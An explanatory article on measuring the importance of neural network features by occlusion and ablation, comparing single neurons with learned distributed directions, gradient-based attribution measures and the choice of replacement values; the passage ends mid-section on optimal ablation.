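# Measuring the importance of neural network features by occlusion, and whether distributed representations matter more than single neurons

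## What are neurons, directions and distributed representations?

Occlusion measures how much a neural network relies on one of its internal features. A researcher removes the feature, runs the network again and records how far the score of the predicted class falls. The feature can be a single neuron or a pattern spread over many neurons, and researchers disagree about which kind a network's decisions depend on more.

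Neuroscientists once favoured the "grandmother cell" theory that particular neurons respond to particular objects or people, such as one's grandmother. The rival idea is that a concept can be spread across many units. It entered neural network research in 1986 through work by Geoffrey Hinton and others, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what happens inside networks.

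### Inside an image classifier

ResNet50 is a 50-layer image classifier. It takes a photograph, returns a score for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and picks the right class about 76% of the time. It is the main network in *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), a study whose 2026 version reached different conclusions about neurons and distributed features.

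Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple function. The resulting list for a given image is the layer's activation vector, and each entry is a neuron. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, so its layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and "neuron" usually means a channel, the output of one filter over all positions. The last activation vector before the scores has 2,048 entries. The simple function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so activations straight out of a ReLU are never negative.

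We can split the network in two at the layer of interest. The first part turns an image x into an activation vector a, and the second part turns a into a raw score for each class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, and a further step converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities. At the last layer, the second part is only a weighted sum, so the logit for "St Bernard" is y = a·w + b, where w holds one weight per neuron and b is a constant.

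### Two descriptions of one activation

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a photograph of a dog on a lawn produces the activation vector (1, 2). This vector describes the photograph in the neuron basis, as one unit of neuron 1 and two units of neuron 2.

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, the direction for a dog's face might be (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for grass (−0.6, 0.8). To find how strongly each one is present in the activation vector (1, 2), we multiply the direction and the activation entry by entry and add the results. This gives 0.8×1 + 0.6×2 = 2 for the dog's face and −0.6×1 + 0.8×2 = 1 for grass, so the activation is two units of dog's face plus one unit of grass. The two directions form another basis, which means that every activation vector can be written as a combination of them in exactly one way.

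Describing the activations by directions instead of neurons changes what we can remove, but not the network itself. Deleting neuron 1 leaves (0, 2), whereas deleting the dog-face direction leaves one unit of the grass direction.

Looking only at individual neurons can also hide variables that a network represents in a different basis. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network in which no hidden neuron matches either of the variables that the researchers were looking for. After a change of basis, the first hidden dimension equals the first input and the second hidden dimension equals the second input.

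### Why the neuron basis is privileged

The choice of basis is arbitrary in some parts of some networks. If it were arbitrary everywhere, there would be little reason to study neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. If you multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and multiply the weights that follow by its inverse, the model computes exactly what it did before, but the embeddings have completely different coordinates.

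An elementwise function such as the ReLU removes this freedom, because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, one unit of pure grass is (−0.6, 0.8). The ReLU turns it into (0, 0.8), which is 0.48 units of dog's face and 0.64 of grass. If the ReLU had acted on the dog and grass coordinates, 0 and 1, it would have left them unchanged. The ReLU never moves anything from one neuron to another, but it can mix directions that lie at an angle to the neurons. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron basis of such a layer a privileged basis. The ReLU encourages features to line up with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it.

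There is some evidence that the incentive matters in image classifiers. *Network Dissection* (2017) studied a version of AlexNet, an early classifier, that recognises scenes. It rotated the 256 channels of the fifth convolutional layer into random new bases. The further the rotation went, the fewer of the new axes matched concepts that people have names for. This counts against a remark in the 2024 version of *Local vs distributed representations* that neurons might be no more meaningful than arbitrary directions. It doesn't count against directions in general, because the later comparisons use directions that an algorithm has searched for, which are a harder test for neurons than random ones.

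### Local and distributed codes

In a local representation, each feature has its own neuron, while in a distributed representation, a pattern over many neurons represents the feature. In the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) observes that some neurons seem to encode specific concepts, but many others have no clear mapping to any.

The word "distributed" can describe more than one arrangement. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates this with coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off. A purely local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A code with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape needs only eight, and a red square switches on two of them. Olah calls this composition. The object is spread over two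 neurons, but "red" still has its own neuron. Four neurons are also enough, because four on-off switches have sixteen settings, one for each coloured shape. This is an extreme form of superposition, and its drawback is that, for most colours, no weighted sum of the four neurons can pick out all the objects of that colour.

Olah mentions one more case, in which the features are only rotated away from the neurons, as the dog's face and the grass were above. He sets it aside as trivial, which is fair if the question is about geometry. It is less trivial when neurons are removed one at a time, because both neurons in a layer can then seem to contribute to two features that are perfectly separate.

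### Three features in two neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns is polysemantic. A well-known neuron in Inception v1, another image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that the network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

Here is how three features fit into two neurons. Give them directions at 120 degrees to one another:

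- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

These activations can be negative, as they can before a ReLU. When A alone is present at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). Reading each direction by the same multiply-and-add rule gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. The two false readings are called interference, and a ReLU sets them to 0, which leaves the correct strength for every feature. When A and B are both present at strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features come out at half strength. When all three are present at strength 1, their vectors cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

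Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn, through training alone, to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

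Their analysis of the training loss explains why. Representing a feature lowers the loss, while overlap between two directions raises it. In the linear version, once every dimension is in use, the increase from overlap always exceeds the reduction from representing another feature. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is present, which is why the −0.5 readings above did no harm. Large layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions n, even though only n directions can be mutually perpendicular.

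Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and others in 2024 showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so finding a polysemantic neuron does not establish superposition.

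The 2026 version of *Local vs distributed representations* scored how closely learned directions line up with single neurons, on a scale where 1 means that a direction is a single neuron and 0 means that it draws equally on all of them. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, an older classifier, so ResNet50's learned directions are more distributed. This may indicate more superposition, as the paper concludes, but a rotation without superposition would also lower the score.

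### How researchers find directions

In the examples so far the directions were given. In a real network someone has to find them, and the standard approach is dictionary learning. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe most of the methods in use as versions of one problem:

A ≈ UVᵀ

A is a table of activations with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. Each column of V is a direction, also called a dictionary element. Each row of U lists how much each direction contributes to one image's activations. For the dog on the lawn, the row of A is (1, 2) and the row of U is (2, 1). The algorithm searches for the U and V that minimize the squared differences between A and its reconstruction from U and V. Without more constraints, many pairs would fit equally well, and the methods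 differ in the constraints they add.

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be perpendicular. For a given number of directions, it reconstructs the activations with the least error. But its weights can be negative, so it may describe an image as a large amount of one thing minus a large amount of another. PCA also picks the directions along which the activations vary most, so it may miss a dog's head that appears in every picture of a class.

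Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V, so it could not return the grass direction above, which contains −0.6. It can only add parts together, not cancel them, and its directions need not be perpendicular. It requires non-negative activations, which ResNet50 produces after each ReLU. *Local vs distributed representations* uses NMF.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that computes the weights from the activations, then rebuilds the activations from the weights. Training pushes most of the weights for any one image to zero, either by penalizing their total size or by setting a fixed limit on how many can be nonzero. The dictionary usually has more directions than the layer has neurons, which is desirable if superposition is real.

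Fel and colleagues compared PCA and NMF on ten ImageNet classes. At the last layer of ResNet50, PCA had a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 and NMF 0.57, so forbidding negative numbers increased the error only slightly. NMF was much more consistent across different subsets of images, with an instability score of 0.14, against 0.38 for PCA.

None of these methods reproduces the activations exactly, so they leave an error that using the neurons themselves would not. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that learned directions only approximate the original model and that nobody can interpret the error.

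### Present, recognisable, used

A direction can help reconstruct a network's activations even if the network doesn't need it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard, for which a "grass" direction may be important for describing the activations but make little difference to whether the network classifies the dog correctly.

The first question is whether the concept is present in the activations. Researchers often test this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts "grass" or "no grass" from the activation vector. A successful probe shows little more than that the information can be read from the activations. Olah points out that a probe for "red" would succeed on the sixteen-neuron code for coloured shapes by adding up the neurons for red objects, even though the code has no feature for red.

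*Local vs distributed representations* tested whether people can recognise the feature that a neuron or direction responds to. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate it and nine that barely do, then chose which of two further images belonged with the first group. For ResNet50, in the version of the task that tried to rule out guessing from the type of object, they were right 85.1% of the time for directions and 76.2% for neurons. Language models can also describe what a unit responds to. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports an automatic description of one unit in a vision model as responding to green vegetation, with its leaves, grass and plants. The description is clear, but it doesn't show whether any classification depends on the vegetation.

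A layer can contain a feature that the output doesn't depend on. Suppose the two-neuron layer is the last one before the scores, and the St Bernard weights are w = (4, 3) with b = 0. The logit for the activation (1, 2) is 4×1 + 3×2 = 10. Removing the unit of grass changes the activation to (1.6, 1.2), but the logit is still 4×1.6 + 3×1.2 = 10. The grass contributed nothing to the logit, even though removing it changed both neurons and the logit depends on both.

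Real image classifiers often use the background. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) found that they can reach a non-trivial accuracy from the background alone. When the backgrounds were chosen to mislead, the models misclassified up to 87.5% of images whose foregrounds they had classified correctly. So we can't assume that a classifier ignores the grass behind a St Bernard. At the last layer, we can tell from the weights whether the grass affects the output, as in the example. In earlier layers, the activations still have to pass through more ReLUs, so no single set of weights gives the answer. The direct way to find out is to remove the grass from the activations and run the rest of the network again.

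## How does occlusion measure the importance of a feature?

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture, ran the network for each position and recorded the probability of the correct class. With a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square covered the face but not a ball in the same picture, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

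They also examined the channel in the fifth layer that responded most strongly to each picture. For the Pomeranian, this channel responded to the dog's face. For a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to the text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. For a picture with several objects, it responded to faces, but the classification depended on the dog. Although there are only three pictures, they show that a strong activation is not necessarily important to the classification.

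The result also depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on heatmaps for image classifiers, tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. A feature's importance can also be negative. Covering some parts of the picture raised the score for "tiger cat", perhaps because those parts contained evidence for another class.

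### Three choices in every removal method

Many other methods explain a prediction by removing something and measuring the effect. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, describe 26 of them by three choices: how the method removes a feature, which output it watches, and how it summarises the effects. Occlusion sets the feature to zero, watches the prediction and removes one feature at a time:

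importance of feature i = s(all features) − s(all features except i)

Here s is the output that the researcher watches. Each of the other methods in this table differs from occlusion in one choice.

| Method | How it removes a feature | Output it watches | How it summarises the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets it to zero | Prediction | Removes one feature at a time |
| PredDiff | Averages over values that are likely given the other features | Prediction | Removes one feature at a time |
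| CXPlain | Sets it to zero | Error of the prediction | Removes one feature at a time |
| RISE | Sets it to zero | Prediction | Averages the output over random subsets that include the feature |

Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of each image with grey rather than zeros, but they also subtracted the average training image from every picture, which brings mid-grey close to zero. Zero is not always as neutral a replacement for activations inside a network.

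With the second choice, CXPlain needs the true label to compute the error of a prediction, so it measures whether a feature makes the prediction more correct, whereas occlusion measures whether the feature raises the score of a class, even if that class is wrong.

The third choice is mostly a trade-off between computation and completeness. Removing features one at a time takes one extra run per feature, or 2,048 runs for the neurons in the last layer of ResNet50. A popular alternative, the Shapley value, averages a feature's effect over every possible set of the other features. With d features there are 2ᵈ sets, so researchers have to approximate it. Occlusion takes less computation but loses information about how features work together.

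The longer version of the paper, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), connects all these methods to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which we compare two cases that are alike except for one circumstance. If the outcomes differ, we infer that this circumstance caused the difference. If removing a feature also changes something else, we can't attribute the difference to that feature alone.

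### Removing a feature inside the network

The same operation works on the activations of any layer. As before, we split the network in two, now writing f(x) = g(h(x)), where h gives the activation vector a and g gives the logit of one class. Fel and colleagues then apply occlusion to a learned direction as follows:

1. Run the image through h to get the activation a.
2. Write the activation as a ≈ uVᵀ, where u is this image's row of U.
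3. Run g on uVᵀ and record the logit.
4. Set one weight, uᵢ, to zero, leave the others alone, rebuild the activation and run g again.
5. Subtract the second logit from the first.

The result is the logit drop:

φᵢ = g(uVᵀ) − g(u[uᵢ = 0]Vᵀ)

The image of the dog on the lawn has activation (1, 2), and the class weights (4, 3) give it a St Bernard logit of 10. The weights on the dog's face and the grass are u = (2, 1). Removing the dog's face leaves (−0.6, 0.8), which has a logit of −0.6×4 + 0.8×3 = 0, so the logit drops by 10. As we saw, removing the grass gives a drop of 0.

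Removing a single neuron is a special case of the same formula. If V is the identity matrix, the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights u are the activations themselves, and setting uᵢ to zero switches off neuron i. Removing neuron 1 leaves (0, 2) and a logit of 6, a drop of 4. Removing neuron 2 leaves (1, 0) and a logit of 4, a drop of 6.

Both pairs of drops add up to 10. Occluding the neurons one at a time gives drops of 4 and 6, while occluding the directions gives 10 and 0. The dog's-face direction accounts for the full 10 because it is parallel to the class weights (4, 3). In a last layer with no further ReLUs, each class always has one such direction, whether or not it corresponds to anything recognisable in the image.

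Unlike neurons, a learned dictionary leaves a reconstruction error, so the first term of the formula for a learned direction is the logit of an approximation, not of the original activation. Both terms omit this error, so no element gets credit for it. We could instead subtract uᵢ times the element's direction from the original activation, which keeps the error in both runs. This gives the same drop at the last layer, but may not at earlier layers.

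### From one image to one score

A logit drop is measured for one element on one image. To give the element a single score, researchers average its drops over many images, such as all those of a class. The average doesn't show how the drops vary between images. An element with a drop of 5 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest gets the same score, 0.5, as an element with a drop of 0.5 on every image. Positive and negative drops also cancel. The choice of images matters too, because an element that responds only to snow will look unimportant in an average over summer photographs.

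Fel and colleagues suggest another summary, prevalence, which is the number of images on which an element is the most important one. For the class "lemon" in ResNet50, a direction for the texture of the peel was the most important on 90% of the images. They also measure reliability, the network's accuracy on the images where a given element is the most important. A direction for piles of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%. An average logit drop would not show this, because the drop can be just as large when the network is wrong.

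### Why the logit and not the probability

Zeiler and Fergus recorded probabilities, but later work on internal features usually uses logits. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(class c) = exp(y_c) / (exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) + … + exp(yₙ))

The softmax flattens out when the network is confident, so the same drop in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Suppose there are only two classes, and removing neuron 1 lowers the St Bernard logit from 10 to 6. If the other class has a logit of 0, the probability of "St Bernard" falls from 0.99995 to 0.998, a change of about 0.002. If the other class has a logit of 8, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12. An average of probability drops would therefore mostly reflect the images on which the network was unsure.

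*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper on the DeepLIFT importance method, recommends the raw score for this reason. In its example, an input that adds 50 to the raw score adds only 0.5 to the final output. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) also uses raw scores (logits), because the softmax can flatten the output further.

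Using logits to measure importance also has a weakness. If a feature adds the same amount to every logit, the probabilities don't change. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out that such a feature effectively contributes nothing to the classification, yet occluding it can lower a logit by a large amount. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this with a modified network whose probabilities are identical to the original's. A heatmap computed from the modified logits highlights the upper left corner of the picture, wherever the relevant object is.

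*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for using probabilities because the usual training loss compares them with the correct labels, so the logits are only an intermediate step. This is a fair point about what the network learns to produce, but it doesn't remove the flattening.

The DeepLIFT paper suggests computing a feature's contribution to every class's logit, then subtracting the average over all classes. A feature that raises every logit equally then gets a score of zero. The same correction would work for the drop in a logit when a feature is occluded, which otherwise measures the effect on one class's score rather than on its lead over the other classes.

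The choice between logits and probabilities may matter less for ImageNet than for problems with fewer classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that importance scores based on slopes differed considerably between the two, but the gap narrowed as the number of classes in the dataset grew.

### Estimating the drop from slopes

Occlusion needs a separate run of g for every element. These runs take almost no compute at the last layer, where g is a weighted sum, but at an early layer g is most of the network, and the dictionary may contain thousands of directions. Slopes take less compute, because one forward pass and one backward pass give the slope of the logit with respect to every element at once.

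To get from a slope to an importance, suppose that we lower uᵢ by a small amount. The logit then falls by about that amount times the slope, ∂y/∂uᵢ. Removing the element lowers uᵢ by its whole value, so if the slope stays the same all the way down to zero, the logit drop is

uᵢ × ∂y/∂uᵢ

This is gradient times input. For a neuron, uᵢ is its activation. For a direction, the slope is the dot product of the direction and the neurons' slopes.

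*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to explain why the slope alone isn't enough. Suppose your capital in ten years will be 1.05 times what you put into one investment plus 10 times what you put into another. The second has a much steeper slope, so your next dollar should go there. But if you put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. The slope is the effect of each additional dollar, while the slope multiplied by the amount invested is the investment's contribution to the total.

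Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with an average. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline u′, often all zeros, and move in a straight line to the actual values u. At each point on the line they take the slope, and the importance of element i is

(uᵢ − u′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂uᵢ at u′ + α(u − u′) dα

The integral is the average slope along the line. In practice, 20 to 300 points are enough to approximate it. The scores have a property called completeness, which means they add up to the logit at u minus the logit at the baseline.

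Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion is also an activation times an average slope, so we can write all three measures in the same form. With a baseline of zero, each one multiplies uᵢ by a slope, and they differ only in where they take it:

- Gradient times input uses the slope at the actual activation.
- Occlusion uses the average slope as element i grows from zero to its actual value while the other elements stay at theirs.
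- Integrated gradients uses the average slope as all the elements grow from zero together.

### When the three measures agree

If g is linear, the slope is the same everywhere and the three measures must give the same answer. This is the situation at the penultimate layer, the last activation vector before the scores, where y = a·w + b. If we replace a by its reconstruction and write vᵢ for direction i, the logit becomes

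y = u₁(v₁·w) + u₂(v₂·w) + … + b

The slope with respect to uᵢ is vᵢ·w, so every measure gives uᵢ(vᵢ·w). For the dog's face this is 2 × (0.8×4 + 0.6×3) = 10, the same as the logit drop we found by removing it. (An appendix by Fel and colleagues gives integrated gradients an extra factor of ½. This contradicts completeness, but it doesn't change the order of the elements.)

Each element now has a fixed contribution, whatever happens to the others. If we remove several elements, the total drop is the sum of their individual drops.

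### When they disagree

Earlier layers have ReLUs after them, and a single one is enough to separate the measures. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a)

which rises from 0 to 1 as a goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At a = 2 the output is 1. Setting a to zero brings the output down to 0, so occlusion gives an importance of 1. The slope at a = 2 is zero, so gradient times input gives 0. Integrated gradients finds a slope of 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, which averages to 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1.

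With only one feature and a baseline of zero, occlusion and integrated gradients always agree, because there is nothing else to vary. With two features they can come apart. Here are two more small functions, both evaluated with a₁ = a₂ = 1, where each gives an output of 1:

| Function | Occlusion | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough: y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
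| Both features are needed: y = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When either of two features is enough to produce the full output, removing one changes nothing because the other still produces it. Occlusion therefore assigns both features zero importance, even though removing both would bring the output to zero. When both features are needed, occlusion credits each with the entire output. Integrated gradients divides the credit equally in both cases, so the shares add up to the whole output but don't show whether a feature has a backup or is indispensable.

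For some functions, there is no obviously correct way to divide credit among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Occlusion would give each input a score of 1, since setting either to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0.

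Ancona and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They took an image of a handwritten zero and deleted its pixels one at a time, starting with the most important according to each measure. At first, the output changed faster when they followed occlusion's ranking. After about 20 pixels, following the ranking from integrated gradients had a larger effect. Occlusion is good at finding the few features that matter most on their own, while integrated gradients is better at finding features that matter as a group.

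They then tested this on networks for images and for film reviews by removing random groups of pixels or words and checking whether the importances in each group added up to the actual drop. Occlusion matched the actual drop by definition for groups of one, but the correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. The exception was a very shallow network for film reviews, where all the measures agreed for nearly every group size because the network behaved almost linearly. In Inception v3, the deepest image classifier they tested, the slope-based measures often got the sign of an effect wrong.

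The experiments were on pixels and words, so they don't show how often the measures disagree about neurons and learned directions. But they are a reason to check which measure a comparison uses, and the two versions of *Local vs distributed representations* use different measures.

### Testing the measures

The measures can rank the same elements differently, so researchers need a way to choose between them. Fel and colleagues took three tests that others had developed for pixels and adapted them to learned directions.

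In concept deletion, we rank the elements by importance and set them to zero in that order, keeping earlier ones at zero and recording the logit after each step. A good ranking makes the logit fall quickly, so a smaller area under the logit curve is better. For the dog on the lawn, removing the dog's face first takes the logit from 10 to 0. If the ranking put the grass first, the logit would still be 10 after the first step.

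Concept insertion reverses this procedure. We start with every weight at zero and restore the elements from most to least important. A good ranking makes the logit rise quickly, so a larger area under the logit curve is better.

The third test, μFidelity, checks the sizes of the importance scores as well as their order. We pick many random groups of m elements. For each group, we add up the scores, then remove the whole group and measure how much the logit drops. μFidelity is the correlation between the summed scores and the logit drops, and it equals 1 for a perfect measure.

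Fel and colleagues prove that at the penultimate layer, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all get the best possible result on all three tests. As described above, removing a given element at this layer always subtracts the same amount, so removing the largest contributions first is the best strategy at every step.

Their theorems also cover other measures. A measure is optimal for deletion and insertion if it ranks the elements in the same order as their contributions uᵢ(vᵢ·w). It is optimal for μFidelity if its scores are a positive multiple of those contributions plus a constant. The raw slope vᵢ·w, which several earlier methods for learned directions used, satisfies neither condition in general. It ignores how much of each direction is present, so it can rank a direction first even when that direction is absent from the image.

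The proofs require the output to be a linear function of the elements, so they apply only to the logit, not the probability, and only at the penultimate layer. They also assume that we judge a measure by how the output changes when we set elements to zero. Occlusion measures this same change, so at any layer the element it ranks highest is, by construction, the best one to delete first in a deletion test.

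The guarantee doesn't hold further from the output. Fel and colleagues ran eight measures at four depths of ResNet50, on ten ImageNet classes, and on average the results of all three tests were better towards the end of the network. We would expect this if the rest of the network becomes closer to linear as fewer ReLUs remain. But the directions also describe the activations better near the end, so the trend may not be due to the importance measures alone. Either way, a comparison of neurons and directions depends more on the choice of measure at an early layer than at the last layer.

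### A network with exact contributions

Another approach is to change the network so that its logits are sums of contributions at every layer. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this by replacing ordinary layers with B-cos layers, which compute a weighted sum of their input using weights that depend on that input. They also inserted a sparse autoencoder partway through the network and passed only its reconstruction to the later layers. Every logit is then exactly the sum of the contributions of the autoencoder's directions, with no reconstruction error left out.

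These contributions add up to the logit, but removing a direction can lower the logit by more or less than that direction's contribution. This is because the removal changes the input to the later layers, and so changes the weights on all the other directions.

The researchers tested how well their new contribution scores measure importance by running concept deletion on 50 ImageNet classes, with eight images each. They compared the scores with two existing measures, saliency (the raw slope) and the Sobol index (how much of the output's variation comes from an element when all elements are randomly weakened). Deleting directions in the order of their contribution scores lowered both the logit and the accuracy faster than using either existing measure, and the gap was largest at early layers.

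Part of the early-layer result came from a few directions that were active on every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these directions encode an average activation that every reconstruction depends on, so deleting them damages all the reconstructions at once. When they repeated the test without deleting these directions, the sudden fall disappeared, but their contributions still performed better.

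The methods used for comparison were not the strongest available. The raw slope can fail the deletion test even in a linear layer. The Sobol index is estimated from random samples, and with up to 16,384 directions the researchers could run only 4 sampling designs, whereas an earlier method with far fewer directions used 32. Even 4 designs took more than 32,000 runs per image. The researchers don't report results for occlusion or gradient times input, so the experiment is no reason to prefer exact contributions to a logit drop.

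Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more general objection to deletion tests. A picture with some of its pixels altered may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. They found no test that could reliably distinguish this effect from a fault in the network or in the importance measure. The same objection applies to occlusion inside a network, because setting one element to zero can create an activation vector that no real photograph would produce.

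## What should replace the removed feature?

The later layers of a network need a number for every neuron, so a researcher who removes a feature has to put another value in its place. When we switched off neuron 1 for the dog on the lawn, we changed its activation from 1 to 0, and the St Bernard logit dropped by 4. If we had changed it to 0.5 instead, the drop would have been 2.

### Four replacement values

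Researchers usually call the removal of an internal feature ablation, and they name each kind after the replacement value:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value it has on another input, chosen at random.
- Optimal ablation sets it to the constant that changes the network's predictions least on average.

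All four also work for a learned direction, where they change the weight uᵢ instead of a neuron's activation.

Suppose the logit is y = 3a, and a is 5 on every input. Zero ablation lowers the logit from 15 to 0. Mean ablation replaces 5 with 5, so the logit stays at 15, as it does with the other two methods. Zero ablation measures how much the feature adds to the logit, while mean ablation measures how much the logit depends on the feature being different from its average. A feature that never changes can add a lot to a logit, but it can't help the network tell one image from another.

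In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each component adds its output to a running total. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zero ablation is therefore the same as deleting the component, and mean ablation the same as replacing it with a fixed number or list of numbers.

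The choice of replacement can also change which feature ranks as more important. Suppose that feature 1 is 5 on every photograph, feature 2 is 2 on photographs of St Bernards and almost always 0 elsewhere, and both have a weight of 3 in the St Bernard logit. On the St Bernards, zero ablation lowers the logit by 15 for feature 1 and 6 for feature 2, so feature 1 ranks higher. With mean ablation, using averages over all of ImageNet, the drops are 0 and nearly 6, so feature 2 ranks higher.

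Mean ablation can make an important feature look unimportant when researchers average the drops over many images. Suppose a is 0 on half the images and 10 on the other half, again with y = 3a. Replacing a with its mean of 5 gives drops of −15 and 15, which average to 0 even though the logit depends only on a. In a linear layer, the average is always 0 if the mean comes from the same images as the drops. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the absolute values of the drops or by taking the mean over a wider collection of images.

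### Lost information and disruption

Training adjusts the later layers only to the activations that real inputs produce. If removing a feature creates an activation vector unlike these, the drop in performance reflects both the loss of the feature and the disruption from the replacement.

A single ReLU is enough to show this. Take

y = a − 4·ReLU(2 − a)

and suppose that a lies between 3 and 6 on every real image. The ReLU term is then always 0, and the logit is simply a. On an image with a = 5, zero ablation changes the logit from 5 to −8. Only 5 of the 13 units of drop come from losing the feature. The other 8 come from a part of the network that is inactive on all real images. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such parts hidden pathways. Some of them are harmless, but others can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how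 the network normally works.

Replacing a feature with its mean can be less realistic than setting it to zero. A feature that is either 0 or 10 never takes its mean value of 5, whereas a neuron after a ReLU is often exactly 0. Resampling always inserts a value that the feature does take, but that value may be inconsistent with the other activations.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or give it a combination of signals that did not occur in training. They add that almost any change to one neuron creates an unnatural activation vector, because the other neurons in a layer nearly determine its value. An unnatural vector therefore does not show that the measurement is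 wrong unless the later layers respond to it differently.

For the inputs of a model, PredDiff avoids unnatural combinations by averaging over values that are likely given the other features. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. Inside a network, it runs into the problem that Li and Janson describe. If the other neurons nearly determine each neuron's value, a likely replacement is almost the same as the value we removed, so the drop will be close to zero for every neuron.

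Another option is to train the network with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. But this produces a different network from the one we wanted to study. Dropout also encourages redundant copies of features, which makes each copy look less important when it is removed.

In language models, removing a component can also disrupt the output through LayerNorm, a step that rescales the final activation vector to a standard size before the logits are computed. Removing a component usually makes the vector shorter, so LayerNorm enlarges whatever is left. Suppose a component contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10. Without it the logit should be 9.5, but if LayerNorm enlarges everything by 6%, the result is 10.07. The measured drop is then −0.07, even though the component raised the logit.

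In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated an attention head, a component that moves information between words, in the small language model Pythia-160M. On the 2% of words where the head contributed most, zero ablation shortened the vector every time, mean ablation 98.75% of the time and resample ablation 90.66% of the time. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct word even though the head had been contributing to it. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling factor fixed.

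### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to keep spoofing to a minimum. Write f(x) for the network's prediction on input x and f(x; a) for its prediction when the feature is set to a. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(f(x; a), f(x)) over the inputs x

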